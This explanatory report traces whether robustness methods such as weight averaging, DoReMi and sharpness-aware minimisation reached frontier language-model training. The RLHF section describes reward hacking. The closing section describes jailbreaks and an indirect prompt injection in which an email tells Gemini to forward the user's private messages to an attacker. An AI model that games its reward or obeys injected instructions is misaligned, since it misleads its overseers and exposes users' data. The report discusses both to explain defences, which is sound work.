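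DeepSeek-V4's training includes a step that resembles weight perturbation. The model consists largely of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. DeepSeek stores the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers. Rounding to so few bits changes the weights slightly, so the team applies the same rounding at every step of post-training to let the model adapt to the error. The purpose is to run the model with less memory and computation, and the method comes from work on efficiency, so it does not count as spillover from robustness research.

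### General post-training

Overfitting is a bigger concern in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and models often see each example more than once. The Qwen team fine-tuned on over a million examples for two epochs and used weight decay to limit overfitting. They do not mention NEFTune, which might have added little with so much data, as was the case in the TeleChat experiment.

The Qwen team took one step explicitly to improve robustness. They wrote hundreds of different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and used them in post-training. The model then performed well under different system prompts, and its results varied less.

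DeepSeek's post-training relies less on fixed answers. DeepSeek uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialised models, which then act as teachers for a single student. The student writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the teachers assign to each token. Because the responses are newly generated, the student has less opportunity to memorise answers, although the same prompts may recur. Noise that mainly prevents memorisation would therefore probably add little.

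### Dropout in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's dropout is the clearest departure from common practice in the table. During pretraining, the team drops 15% of the values in each layer's output before adding it to the signal passed between layers. They write that, as far as they know, dropout this high isn't standard, but that it complements weight decay and improves their test results.

Microsoft tests changes on a "ladder" of models of increasing size. The team first fits a curve, *L* = *f*(*C*), that gives the loss *L* of the existing recipe for any amount of training compute *C*. If a changed model reaches the loss *L*′ with compute *C*′, its efficiency gain is

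$$EG=\frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}.$$

An efficiency gain, a form of compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without the method. A gain of 1.3 means that the existing recipe would need 30% more compute. Microsoft reports efficiency gains for some architectural choices but not for dropout, so the size of dropout's benefit is unknown.

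Still, a setting that developers tested is better evidence than one they copied. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers often copy their regularisation from existing recipes, and that a weight decay of 0.1 goes back to a 2020 paper. Microsoft and DeepSeek use 0.1 for most weights in pretraining, and the Qwen team uses it in fine-tuning.

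Dropout is a general method against overfitting, so its use in a trillion-parameter model does not count as spillover from robustness research. It does show that at least one developer of a very large model still found regularisation useful in pretraining.

### Why a single pass leaves little room for regularisation

Regularisation narrows the gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on new data. When a developer trains repeatedly on a fixed set of *U* texts, training lowers the average loss on those texts,

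$$\hat{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{i=1}^{U}L(\theta,x_i),$$

but the developer wants a low expected loss over all text, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[L(\theta,x)]$. After many passes, a model can lower the first by memorising the texts without lowering the second. On the first pass, every text is new to the model. Each update therefore follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, and a method that discourages memorisation has little to correct.

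In this situation compute is the limiting resource, and extra passes compete with fresh text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give the usual approximation for the compute of a training run,

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion parameters for each token, so its 30 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One-step adversarial training of the AdvProp kind needs three passes per example. With the same compute, Microsoft could have trained on only 10 trillion tokens, and the attacks would have had to teach the model more than the other 20 trillion tokens did.

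Microsoft's account of its data shows how close the run came to a single pass:

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
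| Total | 29.2 | 30.0 | 1.03 |

The total of 1.03 passes understates the repetition because it includes about 12 trillion tokens that the model never trained on. If Microsoft repeated nothing in the last three groups, the model trained on about 17 trillion different tokens, an average of 1.8 times each. About 79% of the training tokens came from the four groups that Microsoft used more than once.

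Dropout may have helped by improving learning from repeated code. Code makes up more than half of the training tokens, and coding tests account for half of the overall score Microsoft uses to judge changes, so such an improvement would raise that score noticeably. Microsoft does not report testing this explanation.

The figures also show that Microsoft had plenty of text but too little of the kind it valued most. It left most of its multilingual text unused but made more than five passes over its mathematics data. Even so, it limited pretraining to eight passes over any dataset.

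One published recipe included stricter limits on sources that the model seemed to have memorised, for later training on a selected part of the data. To identify these sources, the developers compared two pretraining checkpoints and calculated how much of the improvement on each source came from tokens that the later checkpoint predicted with more than 99% probability. A high share suggests that the model is reciting the source or that the source is very repetitive.

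Near-duplicates can cause similar problems even when the developer uses each document only once. Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on different data mixtures for about 20 trillion tokens. The model trained on more scientific text did better on science at first, but the other overtook it about halfway through. The team suspects that two sources containing many near-duplicates were responsible. Those sources made up 11.8% of the first model's mixture and 0.3% of the second's. The team now removes duplicates, including different solutions to the same programming exercise, at several stages. Unlike adversarial training, removing duplicates adds no passes through the model during training.

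### Pretraining with scarce data

Repeating training data will probably become more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. They therefore studied how best to train with limited data and unlimited compute.

They gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, repeating the text helped at first, but after too many passes the loss on new text began to rise. A larger network did not solve the problem, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes, the best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Larger models then always did better, with a loss of roughly

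$$L(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43,$$

where *N* is in billions of parameters. The formula gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion, and no model of any size would get below 3.43.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better still. A similar formula predicts that the loss for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as the ensemble grows, or 3.27 if each member trained for longer with less weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of larger models and ensembles. An ensemble takes more compute to run, but they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight such models, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

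Strong weight decay and ensembling do not come from robustness research. Xu and colleagues tested a method that, unlike those two, alters the input. They started from diffusion language models, which learn by predicting randomly hidden tokens and seemed to degrade less than ordinary models when trained on repeated data. With 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for the ordinary model.

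Much of this advantage came from a weak baseline. After Xu and colleagues tuned the ordinary model's weight decay, learning rate and number of passes, its loss fell to 3.42. The same weight decay brought the diffusion model's loss to 3.48, but this is an upper bound, so the true loss may be lower.

They then added masking to the well-tuned ordinary model. For each text *x*, the method creates a copy *x̃* in which a special mask token replaces a random share of the tokens. The model predicts the next token in both versions, and the training loss is

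$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(x)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(\tilde{x}),$$

where NTP stands for next-token prediction and λ sets the weight of the masked copy. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", for example, the model might have to predict "Paris" with "capital" hidden. It cannot rely on recalling the exact sequence and has to use whatever clues remain.

Masking lowered the loss at every model size and with each of five random seeds. The reduction grew from 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. A reduction of 0.03 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 3% higher on average. The largest model also did better on six of eight benchmark measures, including a gain of 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Masking also helped on a dataset of mostly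 code, for which Xu and colleagues had not tuned the settings. They estimate that masking helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much unique data.

The masked copy requires a second forward pass for every batch. Extra compute could explain part of the gain in the AdvProp experiments, but that is less likely here. Xu and colleagues had already chosen the best number of passes over the data for the ordinary model, so training it for longer would probably not have helped.

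A developer could instead use the extra compute to train a second model and combine the two in an ensemble. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, an ensemble's loss approached a limit as they added models, and the gap to that limit was roughly inversely proportional to the number of models. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss about 0.26 above the limit of 3.34, so two should be about 0.13 above it. That gain is more than four times the largest gain from masking, though the comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues used twice as much unique text. Two models also take twice the compute to run, unless the developer trains a single model to imitate both. A developer could also combine masking with a second model, but the gains might overlap.

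Some of the results suggest masking might also improve robustness. Xu and colleagues looked at the positions in ordinary text where masking helped most. The next word was often a common one such as "and" or "of", but the text before it contained rare names, mixed scripts, broken word pieces or web markup. A model that predicts words better in such contexts may also do so when the text contains typing errors. Confirming this would require a test on deliberately damaged text.

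At least one kind of input corruption, random masking, thus has a role in pretraining when data is scarce. Xu and colleagues took the idea from diffusion models to get more out of limited data, so the gain does not count as spillover from robustness research.

Neither team included adversarial perturbation in its recipe. Trying it makes more sense here than in an ordinary run, because compute is plentiful and FreeLB's gains were larger on small datasets. But random noise did better than FreeLB in the one direct comparison on chat data, and better-tuned weight decay might produce much of the same benefit. A fair test would compare embedding attacks with Xu and colleagues' tuned baseline on the same unique text.

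All these experiments are also tiny by industrial standards. Microsoft's run used 300,000 times as many tokens as the 100 million in the main masking experiments, and it repeated most of its sources far less often. Frontier developers might therefore use these techniques first in mathematics, where good text is already scarce. When Kim and colleagues continued training on mathematical text, they got better results from 4 billion tokens with repeated passes and an ensemble than from 73 billion with the default recipe.

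Some developers have looked for other ways to get more out of each token. In *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), Moonshot reports pretraining its model on 15.5 trillion tokens and emphasises the token efficiency of its optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. DeepSeek adopted a closely related optimiser, partly because it helps the model learn faster. A better optimiser can help even when the model sees each text only once, so it is more useful in current pretraining than a method that mainly prevents memorisation.

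### The limits of disclosure

Published recipes cover models close to the frontier, but not the most capable ones. On reasoning tests, DeepSeek reports that DeepSeek-V4 performs slightly worse than two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimates that it trails the state of the art by about three to six months.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards for their closed models. These mainly describe the model's capabilities, risks and the developer's safety tests, so the grade for robustness methods in these models' pretraining is "unknown".

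Adversarial perturbation throughout pretraining is unlikely at any company with enough text, because the compute for its extra passes could be used to train on fresh text instead. Dropout and masking are harder to rule out. Dropout adds almost no compute, masking could be worthwhile wherever a developer repeats scarce data, and a closed developer could use either without outsiders knowing. Even Microsoft qualified its statement about standard dropout practice with "to our knowledge", since its competitors need not publish their settings.

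Outsiders cannot reliably tell from a model's released weights whether it was trained with dropout or embedding noise, because these techniques act during training and add no parts to the finished model. Detailed reports also omit information. Microsoft withholds its full list of datasets for privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. It also trained several thousand small models to choose its data mixture but describes only a few of the experiments.

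Adversarial perturbation in language-model pretraining is best graded "academic only" for the open recipes. Microsoft researchers showed with ALUM in 2020 that it was possible, but it appears in neither Microsoft's nor DeepSeek's 2026 pretraining recipe.

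## Three methods traced from robustness papers to large-model training

The open language-model recipes of 2025 and 2026 show no sign of adversarial perturbation. Three other ideas linked to robustness were more likely to be adopted because they don't change the training inputs. Weight averaging combines finished models, worst-group weighting can set the proportions of the training data, and sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights. Developers seldom record where a step in a recipe came from, so the evidence for tracing these methods is citations, shared authors and the wording of technical reports.

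### WiSE-FT: averaging a model before and after fine-tuning

CLIP can classify images zero-shot by comparing each one with the names of the classes. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy considerably, but the model gets worse at recognising the same kinds of object in sketches or unusual photographs. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to get the higher accuracy without losing the robustness.

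Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), takes the parameters θ₀ of the zero-shot model and the parameters θ₁ of the fine-tuned one and averages them position by position:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

The mixing coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning changed one parameter from 0.20 to 0.30, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.25. The averaging needs no further training and produces a single model of the original size and speed.

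The table gives accuracy in per cent for a large CLIP model, fine-tuned in all its layers and then averaged with α = 0.5.

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new collection made the same way) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (sculptures, paintings and other renditions) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
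| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often mislabel) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beats both original models on all six tests. Choosing one of the two at random for each image would give only 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets. The averaged model scored 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model under distribution shift but only 0.6 points higher on ImageNet, so better general accuracy explains only a small part of the improvement in robustness.

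WiSE-FT also improved ordinary accuracy. On the seven datasets for which Wortsman and colleagues report this comparison, including ImageNet, averaging with α = 0.5 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points over standard fine-tuning. But when they fine-tuned only CLIP's last layer on ImageNet, averaging lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, while raising accuracy on the shifted sets from 72.6% to 75.9%.

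It is surprising that this works, because neural networks are non-linear and averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch typically gives a model that does no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and seems to stay in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. The two models also make different mistakes. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each has more influence where it is more reliable.

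### Model soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. Their main recipe, the greedy soup, goes as follows:

1. Rank the fine-tuned models by accuracy on images held back from training.
2. Start with the best one.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it there only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
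4. Continue down the list.

"Model Soups" compared soups with ensembles, which have to run every model on each image. The CLIP model in the table is smaller than the one in the WiSE-FT experiment. ViT-G is a large vision transformer that Google pretrained on three billion images.

| Model and method | ImageNet accuracy | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best of 72 models | 80.38 | 47.83 |
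| CLIP, average of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| CLIP, greedy soup of 5 | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| CLIP, ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| ViT-G, best of 58 models | 90.72 | 84.38 |
| ViT-G, greedy soup of 14 | 90.94 | 85.02 |
| ViT-G, greedy ensemble | 90.93 | 84.33 |

The ViT-G soup set an ImageNet record. It beat the best single model by 0.22 points, or 110 of the 50,000 test images, which is statistically significant but small. Gains on text were also modest in preliminary tests on four GLUE tasks, where a greedy soup of BERT models gained 0.7 points on one, 0.5 on another and nothing on the other two.

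Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for when a soup of two models can match an ensemble of the same two. With α as the mixing coefficient again, the difference in loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\Delta f)\big]\right),$$

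where Δ*f* is the difference between the two models' outputs and β a scaling constant. The first term favours the soup if the loss curves upwards along the line between the models, as it does when both lie on the slopes of a common valley. The second always favours the ensemble, and it grows when the models disagree and the soup is unsure of its answer. The approximation fails for models fine-tuned with a high learning rate, which end up far from the starting point. The greedy recipe often rejects these.

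WiSE-FT was designed to improve robustness, while model soups was meant to improve both accuracy and robustness. Open Philanthropy helped fund *Model soups* and several of the adversarial-training and noise papers.

### The older line from optimisation

Researchers had been averaging weights for decades before WiSE-FT. Polyak and Ruppert, working around 1990, averaged the successive parameter values θ₁, θ₂, … of a single optimisation run:

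$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t .$$

Stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, averages the parameters of checkpoints saved along one training run. Each training step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient, so the parameters keep jumping around a good solution, and averaging cancels some of the jumps. An exponential moving average does the same but gives recent steps more weight. Both methods were meant to improve optimisation and performance on new data. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge this history and describe their own work as revisiting such techniques with distribution shift in mind.

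It is unclear how much the robustness papers added to the older methods. In the WiSE-FT experiments, only methods that average weights achieved the best combinations of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. One of these methods, a moving average over a single fine-tuning run, was an existing optimisation technique, so developers could have obtained at least part of the benefit without the robustness papers.

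The ViT-G experiment gives an estimate of what the newer form adds. Wortsman and colleagues stored every run as moving averages, so the best single model in their table already benefited from averaging within a run. The soup's gains over that model, 0.22 points on ImageNet and 0.64 on the shifted sets, therefore came from combining independent runs.

### Reward models and chat policies

Weight averaging reached language-model post-training mainly through researchers at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If training continues long enough, the policy usually begins reward hacking, which means it exploits weaknesses in the reward model to get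 high scores for answers that people don't like.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, treated reward hacking partly as a robustness problem. As the policy changes, it writes answers increasingly unlike those the reward model learned from, which is a distribution shift. The human choices are also noisy. In the data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. WARM (weight averaged reward models) trains *M* reward models from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings and the data in different orders, and averages their parameters:

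$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m .$$

An ensemble of *M* reward models would need *M* passes to score each answer, while WARM needs one. According to Ramé and colleagues, averaging weights is also more robust to wrong labels than ensembling. Each run memorises the wrong labels differently, and averaging the weights keeps mostly what the runs have in common, whereas an ensemble of the same models retains the memorised errors.

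On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The researchers chose each winner using the preference measure that served as their oracle, so it is uncertain how closely the figure reflects readers' preferences. They also tried the older approach of averaging checkpoints from one run, which took less compute but produced less accurate reward models than WARM, apparently because early checkpoints were weak and late ones were too similar to each other.

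A related method, described in *Rewarded soups* (2023), had already averaged policies, mainly to trade off competing preferences. It fine-tunes one model separately for several rewards and then interpolates between the resulting models, so that a developer can choose a balance afterwards. The paper suggests that the stabilising effect of averaging may explain some of the unexpectedly good results, and credits model soups for this idea.

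Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined the old and new lines in one procedure for training policies. RLHF normally penalises a policy for moving away from an anchor, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}\big).$$

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, KL measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty protects what the model learned in pretraining and limits reward hacking, but it also prevents the policy from improving much. WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) tries to ease this conflict by averaging weights in three places:

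1. **During each run.** The anchor is a moving average of the policy itself. Each step replaces 1% of the anchor with the current policy, so the share of the starting weights in the anchor halves about every 69 steps, and the restraint gradually loosens. This comes from the older line.
2. **Between runs.** WARP merges several independently trained policies, following model soups. It uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the size of the changes. If two runs make changes of length 1 at right angles to each other, their ordinary average has a length of only 0.71, and spherical interpolation restores it to 1.
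3. **Back towards the start.** WARP averages the merged policy with the model from which the runs began, which is the WiSE-FT formula. The result is the starting point for the next round.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B, a small open Google model, and report higher rewards at the same distance from the starting model. The finished model is no larger or slower than an ordinary one, but training takes much more compute because each round needs several reinforcement-learning runs.

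### Model merging in released models

The older form of weight averaging, which averages weights along a single training run, is easy to find in released models. EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt both list it in their recipes.

The newer line reached Google's open models in stages. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on the first Gemma models, came out two months after WARM. It describes RLHF with a reward model trained on human preferences and a new reinforcement-learning algorithm, but doesn't mention weight averaging. To limit reward hacking, the Gemma team used a large model as an automatic judge to compare candidate models' answers with those of baseline models.

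The next two generations did use it. For Gemma 2, Google averaged models from runs with different training settings, as in model soups, and its 2024 report cites Ramé and colleagues for this step. Ramé, Hussenot and Sessa worked on both WARP and the Gemma 2 report, according to the references in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026). According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google based that model's reinforcement-learning phase on improved versions of WARM, WARP and a third method, BOND. These reports document a link from robustness research to a released model, but the citations do not show how much averaging improved the result. Whether Google's closed Gemini models use the same methods is unknown.

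Ramé and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers of open models outside the large companies were increasingly merging weights. Merging suits small developers because they can combine models that others have fine-tuned, without training anything themselves.

Some developers in 2026 combine models by distillation instead of averaging their weights. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, one for science and competitive coding, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. *MAI-Thinking-1* explains that the team then collected answers from all three and trained a single model on them. The team used several checkpoints of each of the first two specialists, because varied examples had helped in earlier experiments. DeepSeek also used distillation, with more than ten specialised teachers.

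Microsoft and DeepSeek may have preferred distillation because it does not require the models to have similar weights. Long reinforcement-learning runs on different tasks could make the specialists' weights so different that their average performs badly, as happened with image models fine-tuned at high learning rates. Distillation also lets a developer adjust each specialist's influence by choosing the examples. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of Microsoft's examples but only 2% of the tokens, because answers to scientific problems are so long.

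Microsoft also handled noise in its reward model without WARM's kind of averaging. The model reads several candidate answers at once and scores the later ones less reliably, so the team runs it once for each candidate, with that candidate placed first, and uses only that candidate's score. The team adds judgements from other AI models and, where possible, automatic checks such as whether an answer stays under a word limit.

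The table grades each form of averaging by origin and adoption.

| Method | What it averages | Origin | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak averaging, moving averages, stochastic weight averaging | Successive versions from one run | Optimisation and generalisation | In released frontier recipes |
| WiSE-FT | The model before and after fine-tuning | Robustness | Probably in Gemma 3, as a stage of WARP |
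| Model soups | Independent fine-tuning runs | Accuracy and robustness together | In a record research classifier; the same kind of averaging in Gemma 2 |
| WARM | Independent reward models | Robustness | In a released model, Gemma 3, in an improved version |
| WARP | Chat policies, in three ways | Answer quality and retention of pretrained knowledge, using parts from both lines | In a released model, Gemma 3, in an improved version |

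The phrase "model merging" in a technical report is therefore not enough to credit robustness research with a gain. Part of the gain counts as capability spillover from that research if the developer averaged independent runs or interpolated back to the starting model, but none of it does if the developer averaged checkpoints from one run. The size of that part is debatable, because the finding that fine-tuned models can be averaged came from general research on how neural networks train.

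### Group DRO and DoReMi

Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group of data a model handles worst. A standard way to solve this problem gives each group *g* a weight *w*, starts with equal weights and updates them after every step according to the group's loss:

$$w_g\leftarrow\frac{w_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} w_h\,e^{\eta L_h}} .$$

With two groups, losses of 2 and 3, and a step size η of 0.1, the weights move from 50% each to 47.5% and 52.5%. The model trains on the weighted loss, and the weights keep shifting toward the second group until its loss falls to the level of the first group's.

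The final weights show which groups needed more attention, and this turned out to be useful for choosing the training data of language models. These models train on a mixture of web pages, books, code and other text, and the proportions strongly affect the result. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used Group DRO to choose the proportions. It trained a small proxy model with 280 million parameters, treating each source of text as a group. It then discarded the proxy and used the weights Group DRO had assigned to the sources as sampling proportions to train a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way.

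DoReMi draws directly on Group DRO, which it names as one of its steps. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used it for a different purpose, to pretrain models faster, and never trained the large model on a worst-group objective.

On the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, DoReMi raised average accuracy on downstream tasks by 6.5 points over the collection's default proportions. The large model reached the baseline's accuracy with 2.6 times fewer training steps. It also predicted text from every source better, including sources whose share DoReMi had reduced. Training the proxy on as many tokens as the large model would take about 3.5% of the large model's compute.

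The size of the gain depends on the baseline. DoReMi gained 6.5 points over the Pile's default proportions, which nobody had tuned for these tasks. On the dataset of GLaM, an earlier Google model, DoReMi only matched the performance of proportions already tuned on downstream tasks. This is still useful because DoReMi needed no information about the tasks, but it suggests that a developer who already tunes the mixture carefully would gain much less than 6.5 points.

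### Later tests and the preference for regression

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) later compared three versions of DoReMi at several scales. The versions are called OLMo, proportional and uniform, apparently after the mixtures they started from. The table gives their loss on five benchmarks (lower is better).

| Version | Training compute (operations) | ARC (science questions) | Flores (translation) | MATH | MBPP (programming) | MMLU (broad knowledge) |
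|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.69 | 4.24 | 1.97 | 2.75 | 1.67 |
| OLMo | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.48 | 2.48 | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Proportional | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.48 | 2.54 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Uniform | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.96 | 6.02 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 1.77 |

The first two versions performed almost identically at the largest scale. Even with 50 times as much compute, the uniform version did worse on all five benchmarks than the smallest OLMo run. DoReMi therefore still needs a developer to start with reasonable proportions. In the full comparison, which included other ways of choosing a mixture, the largest OLMo run had the best result on translation but not on the other four benchmarks.

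Microsoft chose a more direct method for *MAI-Thinking-1*. It tried variants of RegMix, which trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a formula that predicts performance from the proportions. Microsoft trained several thousand models with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters. It then searched for the best mixture in alternating steps, first adjusting the proportions within each of about ten categories and then the balance between the categories. Finally, it trained a few promising candidates with about 2.8 times as much compute and selected the best.

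Group DRO is designed for a developer who does not know which groups will matter, so it protects the worst-off one. Microsoft instead optimised a score that reflects its priorities, with 50% of the weight on coding, 17.5% each on mathematics and on other science and engineering, 10% on general knowledge and 5% on multilingual text. A weak result on multilingual text could dominate a worst-group objective but hardly affects this score. A company with clear priorities and enough compute for thousands of trial runs has little reason to optimise for the worst case.

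Both methods share the weakness of assuming that what works for a small model also works for a large one. Microsoft's science-heavy mixture stayed ahead on science at 5 billion active parameters but lost its early lead at 23 billion. DoReMi makes a proportionally larger jump, from 280 million to 8 billion parameters. That jump succeeded in the original experiments, but Microsoft's result is a reason to check any such mixture at intermediate sizes, as the company now does.

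DoReMi uses Group DRO, which was devised for robustness, so its use by frontier developers would be a substantial spillover from robustness research. The best-supported grade for the open recipes is "academic only", and the grade for Google's closed models is "unknown". Google had the expertise to use DoReMi, because Quoc Le, who had worked on AdvProp and EfficientNetV2 there, helped develop it.

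### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) applies the mathematics of adversarial training to a model's weights. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) summarises it as minimising the loss under the worst local perturbation of the parameters:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\epsilon),\qquad \hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}.$$

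At each update, SAM first computes the gradient at the current weights θ and takes a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss. It then computes a second gradient at the shifted weights and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Computing two gradients instead of the usual one roughly doubles the compute per step.

SAM is designed to reach a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Suppose two solutions have zero loss, but moving a distance *z* away raises the loss by 50*z*² at one and 0.5*z*² at the other. Within a distance of ρ = 0.1, the worst loss is 0.5 for the sharp solution and 0.005 for the flat one, so SAM favours the flat one. Flat minima often generalise better to new data, and weight averaging also tends to lead to them.

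SAM resembles adversarial training but did not originate in robustness research. The title of the paper that introduced it gives its purpose as "efficiently improving generalization", so none of its gains count as spillover from robustness work. Adversarial weight perturbation, a closely related method, was designed to defend against attacks.

Researchers have tried SAM on both images and text. Wortsman and colleagues used it for four of the 58 ViT-G models from which they selected their record-setting soup. For text, Bahri, Mobahi and Tay reported that SAM helps language models generalise better. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) cites their work and proposes a modification to extend SAM's use, which implies that the standard version works less well in some settings. Other papers it cites offer variants of SAM that add little or no computation,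 so researchers evidently saw the doubled compute as an obstacle.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models pretrained with SAM lost less of their existing ability when researchers fine-tuned them or compressed their weights to fewer bits. This makes sense because both operations change the weights, and such changes raise the loss less around a flat minimum. SAM did not always improve the pretrained model itself, so a developer who judges a recipe by its pretraining loss could reject SAM even if it would have led to a better finished model.

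No published frontier recipe is known to use SAM. Microsoft's pretraining settings for *MAI-Thinking-1* specify AdamW, a standard optimiser, without weight perturbation. With SAM and the same compute, the company could have trained on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. SAM's grade for frontier pretraining is "academic only", though labs may have run trials they did not report.

Some of SAM's benefit may be available without the extra compute. In the study that tested SAM in pretraining, raising the peak learning rate and shortening the final phase in which the rate is lowered also made models less sharp and reduced forgetting. Microsoft made a similar choice, ending pretraining with the learning rate at 10% of its peak instead of the common 1%, because this gave better results after reinforcement learning. Microsoft does not attribute the improvement to flatness, and the SAM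 study did not cover reinforcement learning, so the two findings may have different causes.

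## Training on attacks to protect deployed assistants

Developers of frontier language models do use one form of adversarial training. During post-training, they train their assistants on attack prompts to protect them against attacks. AdvProp and FreeLB used attacks for a different purpose, to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Deployed assistants face two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an assistant to break its safety rules. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the assistant reads while working for someone else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Google's Gemini to summarise unread emails. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to the attacker, and Gemini may obey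 it. Language models receive the user's request and the retrieved material as one stream of text and do not reliably tell them apart. The danger has grown as developers have let assistants send emails, spend money and edit files.

### The training loop

The details differ between companies, but the general procedure is the same:

1. Give the current model realistic tasks, and have human testers or an attacking model look for text that makes it fail.
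2. Pair each successful attack with the response the model should have given, or set up a reward for responding that way.
3. Train the model on these cases together with ordinary examples.
4. Attack the new model and repeat.

The objective still has the min-max form of adversarial training on images:

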